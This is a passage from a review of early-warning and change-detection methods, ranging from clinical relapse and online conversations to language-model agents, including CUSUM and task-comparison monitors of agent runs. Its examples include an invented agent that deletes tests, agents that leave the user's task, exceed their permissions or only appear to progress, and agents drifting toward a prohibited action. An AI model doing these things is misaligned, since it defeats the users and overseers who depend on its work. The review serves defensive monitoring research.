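A simpler measure seems to work better. *Real-time monitoring of increases in restlessness to assess idiographic risk of recurrence* (Smit and Snippe, 2023) tracked how strongly 41 people coming off antidepressants agreed with the statement "I feel restless". An alarm went off when the moving average of a person's answers rose too far above that person's normal level. The alarm flagged 68% of the people whose symptoms returned and 26% of the others. Restlessness may be an early part of the relapse, which would make the alarm closer to detection than to a forecast, but a patient could still use it.

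In *Early warning signals of bipolar relapse*, Ludwig, Bittendorf and colleagues followed 29 patients for a year. The patients' phones automatically recorded movement, calls and screen use, and the patients reported their sleep. They had 30 depressive and 20 manic episodes. Several indicators changed in the weeks before an episode, but none was reliable across the analyses, and even the best missed the accuracy threshold the researchers had set in advance for clinical usefulness. Each 14-day window held at most 14 daily values, which is very few for estimating autocorrelation.

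### Students who stopped practicing

In *Early Warning Signals Appear Long Before Dropping Out*, Saqr, López-Pernas and colleagues (2026) report a much higher success rate. They analyzed 1.67 million answers from 9,401 students who used a mathematics program in Germany and the Netherlands. From each score they subtracted the average score on that question, to adjust for difficulty. They then computed six indicators over a growing window that started with 50 answers. They counted a warning when an indicator deviated from its own past average by more than two standard deviations, in the expected direction, at two or more successive points. Of the students, 88.2% showed warnings before they stopped practicing.

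However, Saqr and colleagues selected all 9,401 students because they dropped out. The study had no comparison group of students who kept practicing, so it can't provide a false-alarm rate.

The rule has many chances to produce a false alarm, because an average student answered 178 questions and each indicator could trigger a warning at more than a hundred points. Requiring two successive points adds little protection, because neighboring windows differ by only one answer. Two of the six indicators are also the same measurement, since the study defines the return rate as 1 minus the autocorrelation, so a warning from both is no stronger evidence than a warning from one.

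Saqr and colleagues found that 78% of the warnings fell in the second half of a student's record, which they consider typical of critical slowing down. But no warning can come before the first window ends at the 50th answer, 28% of the way through an average record. If warnings were spread evenly over the rest, about 69% would still fall in the second half. The last quarter also contained slightly fewer warnings than the third quarter.

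The paper comes closest to analyzing false alarms when it examines students whose warnings all came in the first half, about 14.5% of the total. It says these students did not later drop out, which contradicts its description of the sample. It argues that most of their warnings were genuine because 78% of these students later had their average score change by at least 25%. Percentage changes mean little here because the adjusted scores center on zero. A rise in a student's average from 0.02 to 0.03 counts as a 50% change, although single scores typically vary by about 0.3. Only 29% of the changes were statistically significant.

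### Why a conversation might tip

*Phase Transitions in Affective Meaning Divergence* (Litchiowong, 2026) studies conversations and does have a comparison group. It starts from the idea that two people can attach different feelings to the same word. For example, one person says "fine" to mean the matter is settled, but the other hears it as giving in. The conversation can continue despite this as long as both keep repairing misunderstandings, such as by asking what the other meant.

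Let q be the probability that a participant attempts a repair. In Litchiowong's model, its value in the next turn is

q(t + 1) = 1/(1 + e^(−β(αq(t) − κ)))

Here α is the benefit when both people attempt a repair, and β is how consistently they choose the option that seems better. The load κ is the effort an attempt takes, which grows as the two people's understanding of their shared words diverges. Since a repair helps only if both people take part, each person's willingness to attempt one depends on the other's.

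If βα is greater than 4, there is a range of loads in which both frequent and rare repair are stable. With α = 2 and β = 4, for example, people who are cooperating attempt repairs 98% of the time at a load of 1. This rate falls only to 85% as the load rises to 1.27, but just beyond that point it collapses to less than 1%. Frequent repair returns only after the load has dropped below 0.73. The collapse is a fold, and as the load rises from 1 to 1.27, the share of a small deviation that remains after one turn rises from 0.17 to 1, so variance and autocorrelation should rise before the collapse.

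### What happened before the attacks

Litchiowong tested this prediction on 652 discussions among Wikipedia editors, each with at least ten turns. Of these, 389 ended in a personal attack and 263 stayed civil. Computer models estimated several quantities for each turn, including how conciliatory and how toxic it was. Vocabulary difference is the share of words that two consecutive turns don't have in common. Difference in emotional meaning takes a word that both speakers use and compares the emotions a classifier finds in each speaker's messages containing it. Only 500 discussions had enough shared words for this measure.

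For each quantity, Litchiowong computed the variance over rolling windows of five turns, then used Kendall's tau to measure the trend in that variance over the last five turns before the attack, or before the end of a civil discussion. The last column gives Cohen's d, the difference between the group averages measured in standard deviations.

| Variance of | Average tau before an attack | Average tau in civil discussions | Cohen's d |
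|---|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary difference | −0.33 | −0.13 | 0.36 |
| Difference in emotional meaning | −0.20 | −0.05 | 0.26 |
| Conciliatory language | −0.13 | −0.01 | 0.20 |
| Toxicity | 0.06 | 0.02 | 0.06 |

The first three differences are statistically significant but go in the wrong direction. These variances fell in both groups, and fell more before an attack.

Litchiowong's explanation is that variance peaks before the tipping point and then drops as the conversation settles into its new state, so the difference between the groups is what matters. This is possible, but it would mean that the shift had begun before the last five turns, so the indicator would be detecting a shift instead of forecasting it. Variance should also rise earlier in the conversation. When Litchiowong moved the measurement back by two or three turns, the groups no longer differed significantly in the variance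 of emotional meaning or of conciliatory language. Litchiowong also writes that the variance of emotional meaning peaks at the tipping point, which doesn't fit the explanation. In fact, the statistical evidence for a difference between the groups peaks there, not the variance.

The largest effect may have a simpler explanation. If hostile replies share almost no words with the message they answer, the vocabulary difference stays close to its maximum of 1 and has little room to vary. One result does fit the theory, because the autocorrelation of the vocabulary difference tended to rise before attacks and fall in civil discussions (d = 0.29). But each autocorrelation comes from a window of only five turns.

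### From two groups to one conversation

Even if the explanation is right, the differences are too small to help much in predicting how a single conversation will turn out. Five variances form ten pairs, and reversing the order of one pair changes tau by 0.2. The groups' average taus differ by 0.12 to 0.20, which is equivalent to reversing at most one pair. If tau is roughly normally distributed, a d of 0.20 to 0.36 means that a random discussion heading for an attack has a lower tau than a random civil one 56% to 60% of the time.

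Litchiowong also trained a classifier to predict attacks from the first 60% of each discussion. With toxicity, sentiment and vocabulary difference, its AUC was 0.55. Adding the trend in the autocorrelation of sentiment raised it to 0.62, and adding the indicators for conciliatory language raised it to 0.63. These gains are the study's best evidence that the indicators contain some early information. But the indicators for emotional meaning, which is central to the theory, lowered the AUC slightly. Litchiowong concludes that the classifier isn't accurate enough to forecast individual conversations reliably.

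A live monitor couldn't compute the emotional-meaning measure in its present form, because the measure uses all of a speaker's messages containing a word, including later ones, to estimate what the word means to that speaker. A version that used only past messages would have even less data. The result also depends on the window length, since the difference between groups was significant with windows of five or six turns but not with three, four or seven.

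The effects were weaker in a second test, on 1,169 discussions from the Reddit forum ChangeMyView, where a discussion counted as derailed if moderators had removed a comment. The variances of emotional meaning and of conciliatory language no longer differed significantly between the groups. Only the variance of toxicity differed significantly (d = 0.16), which it had not done in the same test on Wikipedia.

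Litchiowong attributes the weaker result on Reddit to shorter discussions and a less reliable label, since moderators remove comments for various reasons. The label may well matter, but length is a less convincing explanation. The median of seven turns that Litchiowong cites is for the whole Reddit collection, while the 1,169 discussions tested all had at least ten turns, the same minimum as on Wikipedia, and the effects were not clearly stronger in longer Reddit discussions. Litchiowong also acknowledges that the Wikipedia result may not generalize.

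To warn of an attack in a single conversation, a monitor would have to estimate the risk after each turn using only the turns so far. Survival models of chatbot conversations try to do this.

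## Tests on language-model agents

As of late 2026, no published study appears to have computed variance or autocorrelation over rolling windows within single agent runs and checked for a rise before a labeled shift, as Litchiowong did for Wikipedia discussions. The closest studies measure how long an agent's errors persist, how its hidden states spread out, or how slowly a group of agents changes size.

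### Errors that come in bursts

*World Model Science*, the second study by Song and Cai, contains the most detailed measurements. Its error score uses one number per step to measure how far the agent's picture of the world is from the true state. The indicators require this kind of series.

Song and Cai summarized this series' correlation over time in a single exponent and did not compute rolling indicators from it. The exponent was between 1.38 and 1.52 for StatefulPuzzle runs of various lengths. Their methods suggest that it is a spectral exponent, which is 0 if errors are independent from step to step and 2 if the error follows a random walk, so the agents' errors clearly persisted.

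But one exponent for a whole run can't show whether errors became more persistent before a collapse. The collapse itself also raises the exponent. If the error is near 0 for the first half of a run and near 1 for the second, the exponent moves toward 2 even if the errors before the jump were independent.

Persistent errors can occur even when no warning is possible. Song and Cai also studied τ-bench, a test in which agents serve simulated customers of a shop or an airline. In the shop tasks, errors came in longer bursts than independent errors would. A model in which the agent switches between a good and a bad state with fixed probabilities explained more of this pattern. Suppose an agent has a 5% chance per step of entering the bad state and a 20% chance of leaving it. If we record 1 for the bad state and 0 for the good one, the lag-1 autocorrelation is 1 − 0.05 − 0.20 = 0.75. Yet the risk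 of entering the bad state is 5% at every good step, so earlier steps don't help predict when the agent will enter it.

Song and Cai relate the bursts to self-organized criticality, the idea that some systems drive themselves to the edge of instability and stay there. The standard example is a sandpile that grows one grain at a time and has slides of every size. If agents worked this way, forecasting would be harder, because they would always be at the edge rather than approaching it, and the indicators would always be high. The evidence is mixed. Burst sizes in the shop fit distributions with a limited range better than the pure power law of an ideal sandpile, and Song and Cai conclude that their results don't support a sharply defined critical regime.

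Whether agents enter a lasting bad regime seems to depend on the task. In StatefulPuzzle, the largest burst, measured as the sum of its errors, grew from 7 to 490 as runs got longer. The error at each step is at most 1, so the largest burst lasted at least 490 steps. In ALFWorld, a text-based simulation of household tasks, agents left incorrect states with a probability of 0.97 and successful ones with a probability of 0.82. Neither kind of state lasted long, so there may be few lasting shifts to forecast in these tasks.

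### Injected stress and natural stress

Song and Cai also varied the external stress on the agent in 64-step StatefulPuzzle runs. The stress level predicted collapse with an AUC of 0.979. This is good evidence that stress causes collapse, but we can learn little from it about forecasting, because the researchers set the stress level themselves instead of measuring it from the agent's behavior.

Suppose that 2 of 100 runs collapse under low stress and 98 of 100 collapse under high stress. The stress level then has an AUC of 0.98 for predicting collapse across all 200 runs. Among the 100 high-stress runs, however, its AUC is 0.5, because every run has the same stress level. Knowing the stress level doesn't reveal which two of those runs will survive or at which step the others will collapse, so it wouldn't help an operator whose agents all work under similar conditions predict collapses.

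The test of naturally occurring stress is closer to what an operator needs. In the τ-bench shop, Song and Cai tested whether stress early in a run, measured from the agent's picture of the world, predicted later failure. The AUC was 0.616, so a randomly chosen failing run had a higher stress score than a randomly chosen successful one about 62% of the time. Task difficulty predicted failure about as well, and adding stress to difficulty improved the prediction only slightly. Much of the stress score's predictive power may therefore come from differences in task difficulty.

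Task difficulty alone can produce much higher scores than this. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (2026) cites a predictor that reached an AUC of 0.841 on SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real software bugs. The predictor used only properties of the task and made its predictions before the agent started.

*It's the Problem, Not the Path* (Bulut, 2026) shows how to separate the two explanations. It studies mathematical reasoning without tools, using public data in which one model attempted each of 128 problems 256 times. A probe, a simple classifier that reads hidden states, predicted after four tokens whether an attempt would succeed. Its AUC was 0.849 when attempts were compared across problems. When attempts were compared only with others at the same problem, using the 22 problems with enough successes and failures, the AUC was 0.496,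 no better than chance, so the predictions had mostly reflected how hard each problem was.

In a separate test, Bulut added fifteen measures from the first 512 tokens, including entropy and the geometry of hidden states, to a predictor that used only the problem. The AUC rose from 0.83 to 0.85, but the 95% confidence interval for the change ran from −0.05 to +0.17, so the test was too small to rule out a moderate benefit. A later check found early signs of failure within some problems, but mainly in three where failures were rare. In two of these, failed attempts were a sixth to a quarter as long as successful ones, because the model answered without reasoning first.

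For agents, a rise in an indicator would be convincing only if it also distinguished failing runs from successful runs of the same task. Song and Cai's comparison with difficulty suggests that natural stress might not distinguish them.

### Hidden states that spread out

Liang and colleagues computed two quantities that look more like classical indicators, curvature and variance slope, from the hidden states of three open models with 8 to 32 billion parameters. They recorded one hidden state per turn as the models worked on mathematics and coding problems that a simulated user revealed gradually, and on the shop and airline tasks from τ-bench.

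Curvature is the cosine of the angle between two successive movements of the hidden state. It is 1 if the state keeps moving in the same direction, 0 if it turns at a right angle and −1 if it reverses. Average curvature was 0.03 to 0.15 lower in failed runs in all six combinations of task and model, so the hidden states in those runs reversed direction more.

We can work out what critical slowing down would do to curvature. In the simple model from earlier, a share a of each deviation remains after one step. If this holds in every direction, the average cosine is approximately

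−(1 − a)/2

In the simple model, the cosine is −0.25 for a = 0.5 and −0.05 for a = 0.9, so slower recovery brings it closer to zero. Failed runs differed from successful ones in the opposite direction, as if they recovered faster. But the model doesn't fit all the data, because it can't produce a positive cosine for any a between 0 and 1, and the median for successful coding runs was +0.127. In those runs, the hidden state drifted steadily instead of fluctuating around a stable level.

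The variance slope also seems to contradict slowing down. At each turn, Liang and colleagues computed the total variance of all hidden states since the start of the run, then fitted a straight line to these variances. The slope was higher in successful runs in all six combinations, although the difference was not significant for the airline tasks (p = 0.30 and 0.057). They conclude that failed runs contract into a narrow, unproductive region.

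However, this variance measures progress as well as fluctuation. Suppose an agent's state moves one unit per turn along a line. After 10 turns, the variance of its positions is 9.2. After 20 turns, the variance is 35 if the agent keeps moving, but only 9.7 if it stopped at turn 10. The agent that keeps progressing has the steeper variance slope, although neither agent has become less stable. Liang and colleagues did not remove trends or use a fixed-length window, which would have reduced this problem.

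The agents' actions support the idea that failed runs were stuck. In the airline tasks, three consecutive replies to the user made up 23.6% of three-action sequences in failed runs and 9.1% in successful ones. An agent that keeps replying without looking anything up or changing a booking may well produce similar hidden states from turn to turn.

Liang and colleagues compared successful runs with failed ones but did not label when each failure began. If an agent enters a loop early, most of its hidden states come after the shift, when variance could be low even if it rose beforehand. Their result therefore neither supports nor refutes critical slowing down.

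Summing the variance over all directions could also hide a real warning. *Early Warning Signals Can Vanish or Amplify* (2026) shows that stable directions can mask a rise in variance and autocorrelation in the direction that is losing stability. For example, if a hidden state has 1,000 directions, each with a variance of 1, and the variance in one direction grows tenfold, the total rises by only 0.9%.

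Liang and colleagues also used the two measures to decide when a model should reason at length before acting. They report that this raised success on τ-bench from 24.1% to 39.6%. The table shows the averages over two models and two kinds of task.

| When the model reasons at length | Average success |
|---|---|
| Never | 24.1% |
| On the first two turns | 34.9% |
| On every turn | 35.3% |
| On the first two turns, and when the variance slope is high | 38.1% |
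| On the first two turns, and when curvature is strongly negative | 39.4% |

The reported 39.6% uses the better of the two triggers in each setting. Most of the improvement over never reasoning at length came from the first two turns, before either trigger could act. The variance trigger also fires when the slope is high, as it typically was in successful runs, so the improved results are weak evidence that the trigger detects approaching failure. On the shop tasks with the 14-billion-parameter model, reasoning whenever a classifier predicted that the agent would look something up worked equally well (39.3% in both cases).

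### Simulated societies

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Human Values Matter*, measured lag-1 autocorrelation for a whole society of agents. In their simulation, GPT-4o agents work in factories, exchange messages, and can give each other resources or attack each other. Each agent must use up a fixed amount of resources every day and drops out if it can't. Agents can also spend resources to add new residents, so the population can grow as well as shrink.

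In some societies, the researchers instructed half of the agents to reject benevolence, power or tradition. They compared these societies with one that received no such instructions. For each population size, they estimated the average change in population over the next day. This change was zero at two sizes, a stable one and a smaller, unstable one below which the society tended to collapse. In the picture of the ball, the stable size is the valley floor and the unstable size is the ridge. This is some of the best evidence so far that a system of language-model agents can have such a landscape, although the landscape describes the society and its rules, not a single agent.

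| Half of the agents reject | Distance between stable and unstable size (residents) | Lag-1 autocorrelation of population size | Days for half a deviation to fade, in the simple model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 19.0 | 0.985 | 46 |
| Benevolence | 5.4 | 0.993 | 99 |
| Power | 11.2 | 0.989 | 63 |
| Tradition | 21.4 | 0.958 | 16 |

The autocorrelations fall in the order the theory predicts, with the highest where the stable and unstable sizes are closest. Near 1, small differences in autocorrelation can correspond to large differences in recovery time, as the last column shows.

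Still, slow changes in population would produce values near 0.99 by themselves. If the population is typically s residents away from its average and typically changes by c residents per day, the autocorrelation is about

1 − c²/(2s²)

With c = 1 and s = 6, this gives 0.986, almost exactly the value for the society without instructions. The high level is therefore evidence only that few residents join or leave on any one day.

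The differences between societies are more informative, but slow dynamics could explain some of them too. With s = 9 instead of 6, the formula gives 0.994. This wider spread could come from slower recovery from disturbances or from the design of the experiment. The simulations started with 3 to 33 residents, so part of each deviation may come from growth or decline toward the stable size. A population that grows by exactly one resident per day has an autocorrelation close to 1 even with no disturbance to recover from.

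The simple model also fails to describe how the correlations fade. In the society that rejected tradition, it predicts a correlation of about 0.7 between population sizes eight to ten days apart, but the measured correlation was negative. The population may have overshot its stable size and swung back, in which case lag-1 autocorrelation is not a reliable measure of recovery time.

The smallest difference, between 0.985 and 0.989, could also be due to chance. Zhang and colleagues used 5,320 pairs of successive days for each society. If these pairs had all come from one long simulation, that difference would be only 1.3 times its standard error, while the increase to 0.993 would be 2.8 times and the decrease to 0.958 would be 5.9 times. But the pairs came from many separate simulations, so the true uncertainty may be larger.

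Most importantly, the researchers calculated autocorrelation only for societies that did not collapse, and they compared it between conditions rather than between earlier and later days. The result resembles the early finding that people whose depressive symptoms were about to change had higher autocorrelation than others. It suggests that some societies are more fragile, but it can't show that autocorrelation rises before a collapse. The researchers have records of societies that did collapse, so they could check this without new simulations.

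### Related measurements within single runs

Some studies of reasoning follow a signal through a single response. *Limited Reasoning Space* (2026) analyzed more than 500 runs of Llama 3 70B and reports that the entropy of the model's attention, which measures how widely that attention is spread over the text, typically rises sharply two to four tokens before the reasoning collapses. Software that controls the model could act on such a signal, but two to four tokens are usually less than one complete command, so an agent's operator would have too little warning for most measures.

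*Entropy trajectory shape predicts LLM reasoning reliability* (2026) measured uncertainty after each step of a reasoning chain. The odds of a correct answer were 2.5 times as high when uncertainty changed in only one direction. The total drop in uncertainty was almost unrelated to correctness. This suggests that the order of the values can matter more than their overall change. But the test needs the complete chain, so it cannot warn of a failure before the reasoning ends.

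Slowing down requires that agents have stable states and that the forces pulling them back to those states weaken before a shift. *Drift No More?* (2025) models drift in long conversations as a random process with forces that pull the model back toward a stable level. If this is right, the first requirement is met. *Feedback-Coupled Memory Systems* (2026) derives the second for agents that coordinate through a shared memory. In its equations, the autocorrelation of the agents' disagreement approaches 1 as coordination nears breakdown. This theoretical prediction still needs to be tested on language models.

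*Perturbation Dose Responses in Recursive LLM Loops* (2026) comes closer to measuring stability directly. It feeds a model's output back in as input and measures how much outside text must be inserted to move the loop from one recurring pattern to another. Researchers could repeat this measurement at several points in an agent's run to see whether the amount shrinks before a shift. Forum posts have also proposed that a model's reasoning becomes less consistent before its answers visibly get worse, but this hypothesis is untested.

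Testing whether an indicator rises before a shift also requires knowing when the shift began, and existing labels may not be good enough. Naagarajan and Streif (2026), in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, examined collections of failed runs, with each run labeled with the step that made failure unavoidable. A rule that always picks the last step agreed with the label in 67% to 96% of cases. For failures where replaying the run confirmed the decisive step, the same rule did little better than chance. If most labels mark the end of the run, an indicator that rises toward the end of every run would seem to predict failure, even if it rises only because the context is getting longer.

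## Detecting a shift once it has begun

Detecting a shift that has already begun requires a description of normal behavior and a rule for deciding when the agent's latest steps no longer fit it, but not a theory of why agents shift. Statisticians developed rules of this kind for factories, where inspectors had to notice quickly when a machine had gone out of adjustment.

### Adding up small deviations

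The best-known rule is the cumulative sum, or CUSUM, which the statistician E. S. Page proposed in 1954. Let x(t) be the monitored signal at step t, in standard deviations above its normal average. The monitor keeps a running total S, which starts at 0:

S(t) = max(0, S(t − 1) + x(t) − k)

A CUSUM detector keeps a running total, S, of a behavioral measurement x that averages 0 during normal work. At each step it adds x to S and subtracts a positive constant k, setting S to 0 if the result is negative. During normal work, the subtraction pulls S back toward 0. If x starts to average more than k, S climbs, and the detector raises an alarm when S exceeds a threshold h. Because S can't fall below 0, a long quiet stretch doesn't delay a later alarm.

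Suppose that x measures how far each step's text is from the login task in the invented coding run, and that it stays normal until the shift at step 151. With k = 0.5 and h = 4, the last twelve steps before the alarm look like this:

| Step | x(t) | S(t − 1) + x(t) − k | S(t) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 145 | 0.3 | −0.2 | 0 |
| 146 | −0.8 | −1.3 | 0 |
| 147 | 1.1 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| 148 | −0.2 | −0.1 | 0 |
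| 149 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| 150 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 |
| 151 | 1.4 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| 152 | 0.7 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| 153 | 2.1 | 2.7 | 2.7 |
| 154 | 1.2 | 3.4 | 3.4 |
| 155 | 0.4 | 3.3 | 3.3 |
| 156 | 1.9 | 4.7 | 4.7 (alarm) |

No value is above 2.1, so a rule with a threshold of 3 for individual values would have missed the shift. The CUSUM detects it five steps late, after the agent has deleted the tests.

The best k is half the size of the shift one wants to detect. If x follows a normal distribution, a value of x is e^(δ(x − δ/2)) times as likely after a shift of size δ as before it, so the running sum of x − δ/2 measures the evidence for the shift. *Statistical Process Control* (Bourazas, 2026) notes that with this k, no other chart with the same average time to a false alarm detects a shift of that size faster on average.

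### Fewer false alarms, longer delays

The software company SAS publishes the average number of steps a CUSUM takes to raise an alarm. These are its figures for k = 0.5:

| Threshold h | Steps to a false alarm | Steps to catch a shift of 0.5 | Steps to catch a shift of 1 | Steps to catch a shift of 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 335 | 26.7 | 8.4 | 3.3 |
| 5 | 931 | 38.0 | 10.4 | 4.0 |
| 6 | 2,553 | 51.3 | 12.4 | 4.7 |

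Raising the alarm threshold h from 4 to 5 nearly triples the average time to a false alarm and adds only two steps to the delay in detecting a shift of one standard deviation. With h = 4, the average time to a false alarm is 335 steps, but many come sooner, and about 45% of healthy 200-step runs would have at least one. This falls to about 19% with h = 5 and about 8% with h = 6.

### Estimating the time since the last change

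A CUSUM gives an alarm but no probability. Adams and MacKay's 2007 method, Bayesian online changepoint detection, estimates a probability for each possible time since the last change. At every step, the time since the last change either grows by one or resets to zero, and the monitor gives more weight to the times under which the latest value was likely.

Suppose that 3 of an agent's last 38 commands failed, and that the monitor is certain nothing changed during them. It assumes a 1% chance of a change at each step, and considers all failure rates equally likely in a new regime. After f failures in n steps, the next command then fails with probability (f + 1)/(n + 2). This is 4/40, or 10%, if the old regime continues, and 1/2 if a new one has just begun. Now several commands fail in a row:

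| Failures in a row | Probability if the old regime continues | Probability if a new regime began just before them | Probability that something has changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 50% | 5% |
| 2 | 1.2% | 33% | 24% |
| 3 | 0.17% | 25% | 63% |
| 4 | 0.03% | 20% | 89% |

The last column also allows for changes that began after the first failure. The result depends on the assumed 1%, which is usually a guess.

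The method also estimates when the change happened, but such estimates can be several steps off. *TRACE* (Zuniga, Subramanian and colleagues, 2026) inserted faults into 1,918 records of simulated household tasks. Even a model that could read the whole record missed the onset by 4.1 steps on average.

### Testing at every step

An ordinary statistical test with a 5% error rate assumes the data will be checked once, but a monitor checks it after every step. *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (Şenol, 2026) calculates how much larger a drop in accuracy must be to be detected when the test is repeated. If a model normally answers 80% of questions correctly, a single test on 20 answers can reliably detect a drop of 24 percentage points. If the 5% error rate has to cover 67 successive tests, the drop must be 38 points.

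Anytime-valid tests limit the chance of a false alarm no matter how often someone checks the results. They work like a series of bets. Suppose that 10% of an agent's commands normally fail. A gambler starts with $1 and bets at every command that the agent has changed. A failure triples the money, and a success leaves 7/9 of it. The bet is fair if the agent hasn't changed, because 0.1 × 3 + 0.9 × 7/9 = 1. If the failure rate stays at 10%, the chance that the gambler ever reaches $20 is at most 1 in 20. Three failures at the start would pass that threshold by turning $1 into $27.

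But after 50 normal steps with five failures, only about 0.3 cents would be left, and a later change would take a long time to detect. *Learning to Detect Shifts in Unstructured Data Streams via Monitoring-by-Betting* (2026) describes e-detectors, which combine such bets into procedures like the CUSUM. One version starts a new $1 bet at every step and adds up the winnings. Without a change, the total grows by at most $1 per step on average, so if the alarm is set at $1,000, the first false alarm comes after at least 1,000 steps on average. This guarantee limits how often false alarms occur, but no longer limits the chance of ever having one.

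### When steps depend on each other

An agent may fail four times in a row because it retried one broken command. The Bayesian calculation would count these failures as four independent pieces of evidence and give an 89% probability of a shift. The bets also stop being fair. If half of all failures are immediately followed by another, a bet placed right after a failure returns $1.89 per dollar on average, even though the agent's behavior has not shifted.

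The SAS figures also assume independent values. With a lag-1 autocorrelation of 0.5, the sum of many values has three times the variance it would have if they were independent. By a rough calculation, a CUSUM with h = 4 would then raise a false alarm every few dozen steps instead of every 335. Restoring the 335 steps takes a threshold of about 9, which lengthens the delay for a shift of one standard deviation from 8 steps to about 20. (If an agent really did slow down before a fold, its larger and more persistent fluctuations could set off a CUSUM early. That alarm would be false by the chart's assumptions but useful to the operator.)

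One remedy is to set the threshold from complete healthy runs instead of a published table. The operator records the highest S in each run and picks a level that only 5% of the runs exceed. This accounts for the autocorrelation within runs. The calibration has to use the same sample sizes as the live monitor. When Narayanan and Nagaraj corrected a mismatch in sample sizes in their simulation, the false alarms on healthy agents disappeared.

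Another remedy is to predict each step from the earlier ones and monitor the prediction errors, which are nearly independent if the predictions are good. *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) likewise recommends looking for a change in how the next output depends on earlier ones. Bets also stay fair if their odds depend on the earlier steps.

### Cumulative sums on agent runs

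*Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* (Dubey, 2026) combines both remedies. A small network learns from healthy runs to predict the next step's text, token uncertainty and tool use. The monitor keeps a separate CUSUM of prediction errors for each and raises an alarm when the largest CUSUM exceeds a threshold. Scoring a step takes less than a millisecond.

Dubey tested the monitor on nine collections of runs with real tools, inserting failures at known steps. How many it caught depended on the failure and the collection:

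| Inserted failure | Share detected |
|---|---|
| Repeating the same action | 48–100% |
| Tool errors that lead to more errors | 17–100% |
| Abrupt change of goal | 66–86% in four of five collections |
| Garbled data from a tool | 5–50% |
| Wrong document from a search | 0–20% |

The monitor mostly detects changes in what the agent does, but it needs several steps to detect them, and many failing runs end too soon. In a collection from another research group, 61% of failed runs ended within three steps of the onset, and the monitor caught only 4.8% of the failures at a threshold meant to allow 5% false alarms. It caught 51% of the failures that left at least nine steps after the onset.

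The monitor also missed gradual changes of goal. This is a drawback of monitoring prediction errors, because each step of a slow drift is still easy to predict from the one before.

The threshold doesn't carry over to other agents either. When calibrated on Qwen2.5 7B, the monitor flagged 75% of healthy runs by Llama 3.1 8B. Its AUC on Llama was 0.53, and recalibrating on Llama's own runs raised it to 0.89.

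For tasks with checkable results, simpler checks did better than the monitor. Recomputing an agent's stated total from its tool results caught 60% of failures with no false alarms in 63 healthy runs, while the monitor caught 54% with 11 false alarms. Detection also helped agents recover. When Dubey returned 55 failed runs to an earlier step and told the agent which check had failed, 45% succeeded, compared with 16% when the agent tried again from the same step without that information.

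Unlike these simpler checks, a CUSUM needs a period of normal behavior as its baseline, and some agents may not have one. Şenol had models keep track of budgets, warehouse stocks and similar records over 100 turns. Accuracy fell from about 60% in the first five turns to about 10% after turn 20, even when the questions did not get harder, so a baseline taken from the first 30 turns would already include the collapse. When GPT-4o mini answered the same question several times, the wording of its replies became slightly more alike as the conversation went on. Its answers did disagree more often over time, but the increase was slow and came after most of the accuracy was lost, so a monitor for growing inconsistency would have detected the problem late at best.

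Şenol then replaced the conversation history with a correct summary, which kept accuracy high, and made the questions harder at set turns. A CUSUM on average accuracy over 20 turns caught 6 of 18 changes in difficulty for one model and 1 of 18 for another within 33 turns. The low counts were partly due to a design flaw, since the monitor couldn't raise an alarm before turn 40 and some changes came at turn 34. A later version that used accuracy on each turn caught 14 and 15 of 18, but for Llama-3 70B it also raised false alarms in 3 of 12 conversations with no change. Both versions needed the correct answers, which an operator usually doesn't have. When the later version used a measure of logical coherence instead of accuracy, it caught 5 and 8 of 18.

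If an operator pools six conversations at a time, the smallest drop that a single test can reliably detect shrinks from 24 points to 10. The operator could then tell that a model update has made all agents worse, but not which run is failing.

### Comparing each step with the task

The monitor in *Beyond Suspicious Steps* needs no normal period, because it compares each step with the user's request instead of with earlier steps. Before the run, a language model lists what the task requires. After each step, it fills in a structured description of what the agent did. Fixed formulas turn this description into three deviations between 0 and 1:

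- **Role:** whether the agent stays within what the user allowed.
- **Goal:** whether it still pursues what the user asked for.
- **Evidence:** whether what it has seen supports its actions and claims.

The monitor combines the three into one score u(t), with a surcharge if all three exceed 0.4, and adds up the scores:

s(t) = 0.85 × s(t − 1) + u(t)

The detector raises an alarm if the running total u exceeds 0.75 or a single step's score s exceeds 0.65, and in a few other cases. Like a CUSUM, it can respond to several small deviations, but it discards 15% of the total at each step instead of subtracting a fixed amount k. In one run, the agent had finished setting a computer's volume at step 4 but kept going. Steps 5 and 6 scored 0.47 and 0.38, too low to raise an alarm individually, but at step 6 the total reached 0.85 × 0.47 + 0.38 = 0.78, which exceeded the 0.75 threshold.

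The test used 248 short runs of desktop, financial and clinical tasks. The table shows how many runs the monitor flagged with each model describing the steps.

| Runs | GPT-4o | Qwen3.5-9B |
|---|---|---|
| Left the task at a known step | 78 of 81 | 78 of 81 |
| Only seemed to make progress, or continued after finishing | 32 of 87 | 27 of 87 |
| Normal | 0 of 80 | 2 of 80 |

Most of its successes in the second row were on desktop tasks, where the screen shows whether the work is done. The scores seem to depend on the task, since pairing the steps of a normal run with a different task nearly always raised the score.

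With Qwen3.5-9B, alarms typically came at the step where the agent left the task or one step later, and earlier in only three runs. The monitor therefore detects shifts quickly rather than forecasting them. It could limit damage if the harness held each action until the monitor had checked it, but the test scored each action after it had run, together with its result.

Runs averaged about eight steps, so two false alarms in 80 normal runs is roughly one per 320 steps. At that rate, nearly half of normal 200-step runs would have at least one false alarm. The monitor also uses about 4,000 to 5,000 tokens per step, which takes far more compute than a CUSUM.

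### When a detection is also a forecast

A harmless change in agents' behavior can be an early warning of a harmful one. *Compliant with Local Controls, Collectively Discriminatory* (de la Chica Rodríguez, Vera Díaz and Delgado Romero, 2026) simulated a group of agents that choose among eight kinds of action, one of them prohibited. At a random point in half of the simulations, the agents began to choose the seven permitted actions in different proportions. After 70 steps of this harmless phase, the prohibited action became more common, and the researchers counted a violation once it exceeded 10% of decisions.

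One monitor tracked the share of prohibited actions. Another compared the observed mix of actions, P, with the expected mix, Q:

M = 1 − [H((P + Q)/2) − (H(P) + H(Q))/2]

Here H is the entropy in bits. M is 1 if the two mixes are identical and 0 if they have no action in common. If agents should read and edit equally often but read 90% of the time and edit 10%, M is 0.85.

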